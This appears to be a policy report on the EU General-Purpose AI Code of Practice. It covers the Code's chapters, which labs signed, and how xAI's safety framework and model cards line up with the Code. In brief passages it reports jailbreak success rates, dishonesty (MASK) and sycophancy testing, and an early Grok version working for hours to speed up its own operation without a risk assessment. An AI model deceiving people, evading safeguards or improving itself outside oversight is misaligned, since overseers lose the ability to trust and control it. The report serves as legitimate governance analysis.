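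The main counterweight is the duty to be state-of-the-art. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes "beyond best practice". A lab therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

This duty applies most directly to measurement. The chapter requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models and for modelling and estimating risks, while the tiers need only be "appropriate". A lab therefore has more freedom in how much risk it accepts than in how it measures that risk. It would still have trouble justifying tiers much laxer than its competitors', because the Framework as a whole must be state-of-the-art.

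CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations around the world. If so, the minimum rises as other labs and researchers improve their methods. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already published about their commitments and practices. A newer lab can therefore learn from public examples, but many come from companies with far larger safety teams.

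A lab can also copy much of its Framework's structure from the Code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hosts a Framework whose November 2025 version has sections on timelines to higher tiers, outside evaluators and Model Reports, much like the Code. In METR's copy of the August version, the examples of wider risks, such as those to critical infrastructure and non-human welfare or from concentration of power, closely match those in the Code's appendix. Similar headings are therefore weak evidence of similar caution. The tiers, and what a lab promises to do when a model reaches one, are more useful for comparing Frameworks.

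Another open question is whether signatories can use "marginal-risk" clauses, which the chapter's measure on acceptance criteria neither provides for nor rules out. Signatories discussed these clauses at the July 2026 Taskforce meeting. They generally let a developer judge its model by the danger it adds beyond that of models already available. The argument for them is that holding back one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. An objection is that each lab can then cite the others, so the total risk grows without any lab finding its own share unacceptable.

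### What small firms may do differently

The chapter has lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up. Under the EU's usual definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A young lab with a hundred employees and low turnover can therefore count as an SME even if it has raised enough money for a very large training run, as long as no bigger company controls it.

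The concessions to small firms are modest. A small firm may put less detail in its Model Report, as far as its size and capacity require. It can have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee. It needs only one executive to support and monitor risk management, and the text for small firms doesn't repeat the rule that this person must stay out of research and product development, which matters in a lab where the same three founders do everything. Small firms can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, which the Office "may" provide.

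The introduction to the chapter suggests that small firms are exempt from some reporting commitments, but the measures themselves don't change their deadlines. Small firms must still analyse all four specified risks, find outside evaluators, protect the model and report incidents.

A separate exemption tends to favour established companies. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model, the lab doesn't have to use outside evaluators, update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the lab must know the reference model thoroughly. A large developer can compare a new, smaller model with its flagship from last year, but a lab releasing its first model above the threshold usually has no equally capable model of its own.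 It could use another company's model only if it had the weights and everything else needed for a full risk assessment, which few companies publish.

The chairs thought the threshold needed to change. In their statement, they list options for the Commission, including updating the threshold, taking capabilities into account, and giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. They also suggest that the Commission clarify that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. These changes would matter most to a lab that has used enough compute to pass the threshold but whose model is less capable than the leading ones.

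### What the Transparency chapter adds

A lab that signs only the safety chapter has to keep technical descriptions of its large models for the AI Office. If it also signs the Transparency chapter, it takes on commitments to the companies that build on its models, and its smaller general-purpose models are covered too.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) divides its single commitment into three measures, which require a lab to document each model, give the information to those entitled to it, and keep the records accurate and secure. The lab must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market and keep earlier versions for ten years from that date.

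The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that a lab can fill in for this purpose. It covers the model's design, size, licence and intended uses, the training process and data, and the energy and computing power used. Many answers are short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process, so a small lab with good records could probably complete most of the form in days.

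Some recipients get more precise answers than others. The AI Office can learn the amount of training compute to two significant figures, national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and downstream developers don't get it at all. Developers do learn the types of data used, the broad kinds of source and how the lab processed the data. The lab gives developers their part of the documentation without being asked. It must also answer their further questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if they need the information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties. The AI Office and national authorities get their parts only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose.

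The chapter encourages labs to consider publishing any of this, but it requires them to publish only contact information for requests. The Act's open-source exemption applies to all three measures.

### What the Copyright chapter adds

The Copyright chapter has five measures, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full.

1. The lab writes a copyright policy, keeps it in a single document, follows it and makes someone responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional.
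2. When its crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) gather training data, they don't get round paywalls or other technical barriers. They also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as persistent commercial pirates.
3. Its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may collect, and other suitable machine-readable signals by which rightsholders opt out. The lab also publishes information about its crawlers.
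4. It takes proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and prohibits infringing uses in its terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation replaces the prohibition.
5. It names a contact for rightsholders and handles their complaints within a reasonable time.

The third measure refers to opt-out signals that are widely used and generally agreed but doesn't list them, so labs that signed early accepted a duty whose extent depended partly on later agreement. In December 2025, SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that the Commission was consulting on how to put the commitment into practice. The Taskforce discussed web crawling and opt-outs again at its July 2026 meeting, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

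The second and third measures apply to crawlers that a lab runs or has someone run on its behalf. They barely cover ready-made datasets that others gathered, so a young lab that trains entirely on such datasets may have almost nothing to do under these two measures. It still has to obey copyright law, and following the chapter doesn't prove that it does. The safeguards against infringing output apply wherever the data came from. Where the chapter requires proportionate measures, it allows for the provider's size.

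### A first large model, step by step

Suppose a lab founded in early 2025 has 80 employees and little revenue, and has signed all three chapters. On 1 February 2027 it decides on a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. It plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September 2027 and has no reason to think it would qualify for an exemption.

| Date | What the lab has to do | Source |
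|---|---|---|
| While collecting data | Make its crawlers respect opt-outs and paywalls | Copyright chapter |
| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission that the model will pass the threshold | AI Act |
| 15 March 2027 | Confirm its Framework, if it notified on the last possible day | Safety and Security chapter |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Safety and Security chapter |
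| Early July 2027 | Open a public call for outside evaluators, if it still has none | Safety and Security chapter |
| Early August 2027 | Have the evaluators start, to allow 20 business days | Safety and Security chapter |
| 1 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report | Safety and Security chapter |
| 1 September 2027 | Have the model documentation and contact details ready | Transparency chapter |
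| 1 September 2027 | Have the copyright policy and complaints channel in place | Copyright chapter |
| 1 September 2027 | Publish the summary of training content | AI Act |
| 22 September 2027 | Complete the Model Report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one | Safety and Security chapter |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among the lab's most capable | Safety and Security chapter |
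| 1 September 2028 | Finish the first yearly reassessment of the Framework | Safety and Security chapter |

The dates for the evaluators are the latest that could work, and a sensible lab would start earlier. If the evaluators found a serious problem on 30 August, the lab would have to fix it in two days or postpone the release. As a small firm, the lab can shorten its Model Report and ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators, but it has the same deadlines as Google.

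The March deadline may be the hardest, because by then the lab must decide how much risk it will accept from a model it has barely begun to train. One advantage is that the lab sets its limits before it knows whether they will delay a profitable release. It can change them later, but the AI Office will see the change and the reasons for it.

Outsiders would see much less of this. On release day they could find the training summary, the contact details, the information about crawlers, and the lab's criteria for selecting outside evaluators after release. They might also find summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, but the AI Office would have the full versions.

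Suppose the lab discovers on 8 November 2027 that someone has stolen the model's weights. It has until 13 November, a Saturday, to send its first report. If it files on the 12th, the next report is due by 10 December. If it resolves the incident on 17 December, the final report is due by 15 February 2028. It must keep the records for at least five years. It must also consider at once whether its Framework and Model Report still hold, since it wrote both on the assumption that its security would work.

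## Which newer labs have signed

At least four newer labs have signed the Code. Three European labs, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, signed all three chapters. xAI, from the United States, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several of the best-known labs founded since 2023, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines Lab, are not on the list of signatories, and no single reason explains all of these absences.

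### How the list has changed

The Commission published the first names on 1 August 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the number at 26 but did not make clear whether that included xAI. Two or three more companies therefore appear to have joined between then and April 2026.

| Date | Signed all three chapters | Signed the safety chapter only |
|---|---|---|
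| 1 August 2025 | About 26 | xAI |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | xAI |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | xAI |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | xAI |

Between 17 April and 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office could start issuing fines, the European Commission removed eight companies from its list of signatories and added one, AI Studio Delta. The eight were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

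The Commission has published no reason. The firms may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or they may have remained signatories but asked not to be listed. The Commission may also have reviewed the list before enforcement began and concluded that some of the firms neither developed general-purpose models nor planned to. This last explanation seems the most likely, because none of the eight is known for a general-purpose model of its own, but it is a guess. The timing fits a withdrawal equally well, since a small firm that signed in 2025 for publicity might have reconsidered once the AI Office could demand documents.

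Every large company on the April list was still listed in September, so the fall from 28 to 21, whatever the reason, is not a sign that AI developers are turning away from the Code.

The list of 9 September is the latest known version. In October, Arab 48 still listed Mistral AI as a signatory, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The European Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, so a lab that signed in the autumn could be missing from the list for a while.

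### The newer labs on the list

Of the 21 full signatories, 15 were founded before the 2023 cut-off, from IBM to start-ups such as WRITER (2020) and Anthropic (2021). Three are certainly newer labs, and the founding dates of the other three, AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo, are unconfirmed. Counting xAI, which is not a full signatory, the list includes between four and seven newer labs.

| Lab | Founded | What it signed | Does it have a model to which the safety chapter applies? |
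|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 2023 | All three chapters | Probably |
| Black Forest Labs | 2024 | All three chapters | Probably not |
| Pleias | 2023 | All three chapters | Almost certainly not |
| xAI | 2023 | Safety and Security only | Almost certainly |
| AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo | Unconfirmed | All three chapters | Probably not |

The last column is an estimate, because most labs do not publish how much compute they used. Outsiders can approximate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and then multiplying by six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

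**Mistral AI**, in Paris, builds language models that compete with those of the large American companies. Its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size passes the 10^25 threshold after training on about 14 trillion tokens, which is no longer an unusual amount. Mistral AI is therefore the only newer lab that has accepted the whole Code and probably has to carry out all of it. The company has until August 2027 to make Mistral Large 2 comply, but its newer models have no such delay.

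**Pleias**, also in Paris, specialises in small language models trained on openly licensed or public-domain text. The largest in its first family had 3 billion parameters. A model of that size would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and over 5 trillion to reach the Commission's yardstick for a general-purpose model, so some of Pleias's models may fall outside Chapter V. Its signature on the safety chapter commits it to very little unless it has volunteered one of its models for the chapter's measures.

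**Black Forest Labs**, in Germany, makes image generators. It doesn't publish its training compute, but image models have generally needed far less than the largest language models. Of the four risks the safety chapter specifies, only harmful manipulation is an obvious concern for a company that makes realistic pictures. The copyright chapter probably matters most for this lab, since artists and photographers have an interest in what image generators are trained on.

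**xAI** develops the Grok models, which compete with the most advanced systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI put Grok 4.5 in the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. The bands group very different models together, so this alone proves little, but there is no serious doubt that xAI trains models above the threshold. xAI signed the chapter that is most demanding for a company of its kind, but not the two that apply to every provider.

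All three newer labs that signed in full are European. The list of signatories includes no well-known Chinese developer, new or old, and xAI is the only American company on it that was certainly founded in 2023 or later.

### Four kinds of absence

A lab can be missing from the list for reasons that have very different implications.

- **Nothing on the EU market.** The lab has not made a general-purpose model available in Europe, so it has no duties under Chapter V yet.
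- **A model below the systemic-risk threshold.** The lab owes the duties in Article 53, such as the copyright policy and the training summary, but the safety chapter would be optional for it.
- **A stated refusal.** The lab has announced that it will not sign.
- **Silence despite an apparent duty.** The lab supplies a model in Europe, seems to owe duties that it has not publicly shown it meets, and has not explained its position on the Code.

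| Developer | Founded | Kind of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Nothing on the EU market |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Nothing on the EU market, as far as is known |
| Swiss AI | 2023 | A model below the threshold |
| Meta | 2004 | A stated refusal |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Silence despite an apparent duty |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Silence despite an apparent duty |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Silence, on the safety duties only |

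Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would sell nothing before it. The company therefore has no customers and places nothing on the European market. Reflection AI, an American lab that plans to publish the weights of large models, appears to be in the same position, though there is less evidence for this. Reflection's first major release would change that, even if the model were free to download.

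Both labs could have signed without having a product, since the Code is also open to potential future providers. They either chose not to or never considered it. They had little to gain, because the main benefit of signing is an easier way to prove compliance with duties they don't yet have. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing from their absence.

Swiss AI, a research initiative that two Swiss technical universities launched in 2023, shows why a lab with a smaller model might not sign. Its Apertus model has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so the safety chapter doesn't apply. Swiss AI releases the model and its weights under an open licence, so the Act also exempts it from the two documentation duties that the Transparency chapter covers. Its remaining duties are to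 have a copyright policy and to publish a training summary, and the Code could help only with the policy. Swiss AI has published the summary, according to Maynard.

### Meta's refusal

Meta is not a newer lab, but it has refused to sign more plainly than any other large developer. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. The law firm UGGC Avocats reproduces his reasons in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI Code Of Practice*. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also pointed to opposition from businesses and policymakers in Europe.

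Both objections have some merit. The unlisted opt-out signals in the Copyright chapter create uncertainty, and the safety chapter's requirement for independent evaluators goes beyond the wording of the Act. But the second objection is a weaker reason not to sign if the AI Office measures every provider against the Code anyway.

The Commission replied that Meta would still have to meet every obligation in the Act, Euronews reported. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote at the time, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

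Meta has cooperated with some other European AI rules. In 2026 it signed a separate EU code on transparency of AI-generated content. The European Commission also lists Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs as signatories of that code. Meta has also published a training summary for its Muse Spark model, as the Act requires. When Maynard compared the summaries then available, eleven models from seven providers, including Meta, had one on the official template. Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI had each signed at least part of the Code, but they described their training data in ordinary prose instead of using the template. xAI has since published a summary for Grok 4.5.

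So for a time Meta was ahead of three signatories on a duty that applies to all four companies. This shows that a company can comply with at least part of the Act without signing the Code, and that signatories can be late. It doesn't show how carefully Meta handles dangerous capabilities, because the comparison covers only one duty.

No newer lab is known to have made an announcement like Meta's. Those that stayed out have mostly done so without comment.

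### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese labs founded in 2023, publish model weights that anyone can download, including in Europe. Some of their current models came out well after August 2025, so the extra time for older models does not cover them. These models therefore appear to require a public training summary, whatever their size and even though they are open.

On the day enforcement began, neither lab seemed to have published a public summary. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab, found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, which was founded in 2021. The group's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since raised the count for all countries to 80, so some of the missing summaries may now be public.

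The two labs may also have the safety duties, but this is less certain. The AI Accountability Lab points to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Reuters reported to be comparable to the larger American models. If that is right, the model may pose systemic risk under the Act's definition because of its capabilities, even if its training used less compute than the threshold. The case for applying the duties to DeepSeek is weaker. The definition requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did clearly worse than the best closed models on most of the tests that Thinking Machines Lab ran for its own release in July 2026.

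DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not signed the code or publicly said why, and they had not published the one document that the Act requires every provider to make public. They may have given the AI Office a full account of how they comply, because the formal requests for information in August also went to Chinese companies, which may have included these two.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is the hardest case and the best documented. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in San Francisco in 2025. It released its first model, Inkling, with open weights on 15 July 2026.

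The official template for training summaries includes a question on whether the provider has signed the Code. Thinking Machines Lab ticked "No" in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). This is firmer evidence that the lab has not signed than its absence from the Commission's list. The lab gives no reason, so its answer does not amount to a refusal like Meta's.

In other respects the lab acts as if it knows the rules apply to it. It published the summary on the day of release, gave that day as the date it placed Inkling on the EU market, and named a representative in the EU. Some of its copyright policy matches the Code. Under the policy, its crawlers should respect robots.txt and not bypass passwords or other access controls. The lab also expects this of the partners who supply it with data, which goes further than the Code's crawler measures.

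The rest of the summary gives little detail. The lab entered "N/A" for the names of its crawlers, although a signatory would have had to publish information about them. The template has an entry for the most relevant websites, but the lab describes only types of site there. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the field closely, wrote in *Inkling*, a note on the release, that he found almost nothing of interest in the lab's separate training data documentation and that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

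It is hard to say whether Inkling counts as a model with systemic risk. Thinking Machines Lab has not published the model's training compute, but it has published enough to estimate it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to the lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Raschka, who writes technical analyses of new models, puts the training data at 45 trillion tokens.

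6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The result is about 10% above the threshold. A rule of thumb can easily be wrong by that much, but the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower because the calculation covers only the first stage of training. Raschka reports that the lab then put the model through more than 30 million practice attempts at tasks, which took more compute.

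If the estimate is right, the law presumes that Inkling poses systemic risk. The lab would have had to notify the Commission, and it would be subject to the duties in Article 55 and would lose the open-source exemption. The model card does not mention any of this.

It does contain material for a defence. The lab tested Inkling for all four risks the Code specifies, partly with outside testers. It found the model well below the leading ones in the abilities relevant to loss of control, and concluded that it adds no significant danger beyond that of open models already available. A provider can make a similar argument to the Commission when claiming that a model above the threshold is exceptionally harmless. The benchmark results in the model card partly support this argument. For example, Inkling solved 54% of a set of difficult software tasks, against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But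 the comparison with other open models is a marginal-risk argument, and it is still unsettled whether signatories may rely on such arguments.

Thinking Machines Lab may have made this case to the Commission in private. On the public evidence, its position on the safety duties is similar to that of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though it has been much more open than either about its other duties. If the Commission accepted that Inkling poses no systemic risk, the lab would have only the basic duties for that model, much like Swiss AI.

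That would probably not last long, because more powerful successors to Inkling are already in training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A model trained with even twice the compute would be too far above the threshold for errors in the estimate to matter. If the lab had still not signed, it would have to show by its own methods how it meets Article 55. The lab is also preparing a smaller version of Inkling with 12 billion active parameters, which would stay well below the threshold if trained on the same amount of data.

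## What xAI accepted and what it left out

On 31 July 2025, two days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, xAI announced on X that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. Shah reproduces the statement in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI wrote that it supported AI safety and that part of the Act and the Code promoted it. It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear overreach.

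xAI's only specific objection was about the Code's copyright rules. It didn't sign the Transparency chapter either, but did not mention it, and it didn't respond when Reuters asked about the two chapters it hadn't signed.

Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released its newest model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a release. xAI claimed to have tested the model internally.

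### What xAI still owes under Article 53

xAI has its own sentence below the list of full signatories. The European Commission states there that xAI will have to show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations "via alternative adequate means".

xAI therefore still has all four duties in Article 53. It has given up the Code as a way of proving compliance with three of them: documentation for the authorities, information for developers who build on its models, and a copyright policy. No chapter covers the remaining duty, the public summary of training content, so here xAI is in the same position as Google or Mistral AI.

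xAI probably loses little by leaving out the Transparency chapter. It can fill in the Code's Model Documentation Form without signing that chapter, and the AI Office would have trouble rejecting a form that the Commission has already found adequate. xAI also avoids a few extra promises, such as answering developers' questions within 14 days.

xAI's omission of the Copyright chapter leaves more room for dispute. Article 53 still requires xAI to have a policy for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs. But xAI has not promised under the Code that its crawlers will obey robots.txt and avoid pirate sites, or that it will give rightsholders a contact for complaints. It must instead persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

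These duties already apply to xAI's current models. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 had to comply from the day they reached the EU market in summer 2026. Grok 4 came out before 2 August 2025, so xAI has until August 2027 to make it comply.

### Which company holds the signature

xAI has changed its owner and its name since it signed. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), it became SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The Commission's list of 9 September still has "xAI" and names no legal entity.

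xAI's own documents point to a company called xAI LLC. That company issued the June 2026 safety framework, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains that SpaceXAI is merely its trading name. The training summaries are less consistent. The provider is xAI LLC in the first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, and "SpacexAI LLC" in the second version, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 12 August. Both versions have the same address in Palo Alto and the same EU representative in Tallinn, so they almost certainly refer to the same company.

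xAI LLC is therefore the most likely holder of the signature. Only the Signatory Form could settle this, and it isn't public. If a different company in the group signed in 2025, the group may have needed to transfer the commitment to the company that now provides Grok. A new owner does not by itself cancel a company's commitments, and there is no public sign that xAI has withdrawn or added a chapter.

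The acquisition could matter more for fines, because the maximum fine depends on the provider's worldwide turnover. EU competition law often counts the turnover of the whole corporate group. If the Commission did the same here, SpaceX's revenue would raise the maximum fine for an infringement by xAI.

### The safety framework

xAI had begun a safety framework before the Code existed. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. It took six. The final version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, came three weeks after the signing statement, but xAI organised it around two risks of its own choosing, malicious use and loss of control, and not around the four that the Code specifies.

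In its next revision, in December, xAI (2025) wrote that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a state safety law, and didn't mention the Code. The California law had a visible effect, while the Code had no comparable effect for eleven months. In August, xAI had focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December, it had adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

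That changed with the version of 30 June 2026, in which xAI (2026) cites the Safety and Security chapter and adopts its four risks.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The Code's four specified risks |
| Limits for release | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK | "Risk tiers" and acceptance criteria, with no levels given |
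| Decision to go ahead | Expected benefits may sometimes outweigh a risk that a test has found | Only if xAI finds the risks acceptable |
| Attackers considered | A motivated non-state actor | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors |
| Telling the authorities about a serious event | xAI "may" notify law enforcement if it thinks this warranted | xAI will send reports that the law requires, by the deadline |
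| Outside review | xAI may give outside testers unredacted documents | No commitment |
| Staff who raise concerns | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | A mention of "employee escalation" |

The new version is closer to the Code in most respects. Its Security Goal covers state-sponsored attackers, whom the Code's minimum doesn't expressly include. xAI also takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December it relied on its basic refusal policy because it said its models were still less capable than a human professional. Six months later it said frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and listed filters and monitoring among its defences.

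Outsiders can check less of the June version, however, because it drops the two numerical limits and has no figures to replace them. The limits were weak, but anyone could compare a published result with them. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticised the one based on MASK soon after it appeared. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, which AI Lab Watch considers almost unrelated to catastrophic misalignment. A model could also be dishonest in 49% of cases and still pass.

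The public document also omits the risk tiers that the Code requires and any estimate of when xAI will reach the next tier. It includes little on responsibility beyond "risk owners", one of the Code's four roles. These gaps don't prove a breach, because the full Framework goes to the AI Office and xAI may not have to publish even a summary.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The card cites the June document, which contains no such thresholds, so readers cannot check the claim. This suggests that there is more to the framework than xAI has published. The thresholds may be in a version that only the AI Office has seen.

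Most published criticism of xAI's framework predates this revision. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's measures with five companies' frameworks, but uses xAI's August 2025 version.

### Model cards and outside testing

It is not publicly known whether xAI has given the AI Office any Model Reports, so outsiders have to rely on its public model cards. Because the cards have their own format, a card with little detail does not prove that any report to the AI Office also lacks detail.

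xAI now publishes these cards promptly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on its card. That looks late, but xAI gives 14 July as the day it placed the model on the EU market, so the card was on time for Europe. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as the release. Five days later xAI corrected several results in it, including those for honesty and self-harm.

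xAI's coverage of risks has narrowed in one respect. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, has sections on the Code's four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. xAI's framework listed these risks nearly three months later. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 contain no test of harmful manipulation, even though the framework in force by then lists manipulation as one of four main risks.

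The two newer cards also barely cover loss of control. In the framework, xAI promises simulated deployments in controlled environments, but the cards' section on the models' behaviour covers only honesty, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and, for Grok 4.5, bias. xAI presents Grok 4.6's ability to improve AI systems as a selling point, but the section on this work contains no risk assessment. In one trial, an early version spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation and tested 297 possible changes. Three of the resulting sets of changes are now in use.

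The cards are more detailed on weapons and cyberattacks, and they include some results unfavorable to xAI. Only 0.04% of standard attempts to get around Grok 4.6's safeguards succeeded, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but on another set of attacks, StrongREJECT, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. With its safeguards switched off, Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known software vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, close to the 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model this capable needs strong safeguards, and most of the evidence that Grok 4.6 has them comes from xAI's own tests.

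xAI's record on the outside evaluation that the Code normally requires before release is partial:

- For Grok 4.5, many outside companies measured how well the model writes code or does office work, but xAI names nobody from outside who tested its safeguards.
- For Grok 4.6, xAI gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators and reports that they confirmed its cyber results. It doesn't name them or publish their findings. Scale AI, a data and testing company, ran a test of refusals on radiological and nuclear weapons.
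- On 1 September 2026, nearly three weeks after the release of Grok 4.6, the company LatchBio published an analysis of the model's biological abilities and refusals. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), no other model in the test was better at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks while still completing routine work.

LatchBio's result is the best outside evidence in xAI's favour, but it covers one of the four risks and came too late to influence the release. The unnamed cyber evaluators are closer to what the Code requires, but outsiders can't judge their independence or the time they had, both of which the Code addresses.

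*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. The paper is about the sexualised images that Grok produced on X, which the Commission is investigating under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. A team that small would be hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough resources, but the figure is second-hand and doesn't describe the company in 2026.

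### Training data and copyright

xAI has met the most visible of the duties outside the chapter it signed. It dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before the model's EU launch, and updated it for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, on the day that model came out. Maynard notes that xAI reported using all six categories of data source in the Commission's template.

He also calls it xAI's first such summary. Grok 4.20's model card dates from April 2026, eight months after the duty began to apply to new models. If xAI offered that model in Europe, it apparently did so without the required summary, unless it regards Grok 4.20 as a continuation of a model already on the market before August 2025.

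xAI had already published a less specific account of its data to meet a Californian law. It attached the disclosure to the December framework, and described its data as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" from sources such as the public internet, other companies, users and contractors. Users' data has since become a larger issue. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero for explaining how it tells users that their data goes into training. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were then also trained on anonymised data from people who use Cursor, a coding tool.

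Much less is public about copyright. xAI has no known public copyright policy, though neither the Act nor the Copyright chapter requires labs to publish one. The training summary has a section on how the provider respects opt-outs, but a short description there is not the policy itself. xAI may have sent its policy to the AI Office, perhaps in answer to the August 2026 copyright questions, if it was one of the companies asked. It may also have sent its technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only on request.

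xAI's watermarking of text from Grok, which dates from November 2026, has nothing to do with these duties. It answers Article 50 of the Act, under which AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. xAI would have had to do this even if it had signed all three chapters.

### Why xAI may have signed only one chapter

The simplest explanation is the one xAI gave, that it prefers safety rules to rules about copyright and data. Its conduct in California fits this explanation. xAI declared that its framework complied with the state's safety law, but in late 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Simpson (2026) notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also filed a complaint against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. That law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so opposing it is compatible with supporting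 rules on catastrophic risks.

A company that really prefers safety rules should also do some of the work before it has to, and there is little evidence that xAI did. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, finished its framework three months late, and aligned that framework with the Code about a month before the AI Office could impose fines.

Another possibility is that xAI avoided the chapters with the most immediate risk of lawsuits. A lab that promises to keep its crawlers away from paywalled pages gives publishers a standard to hold it to, whereas most documents under the safety chapter go only to the regulator. Exposure to the AI Office wouldn't explain the choice, because the duties behind all three chapters began on the same day and carry the same maximum fine.

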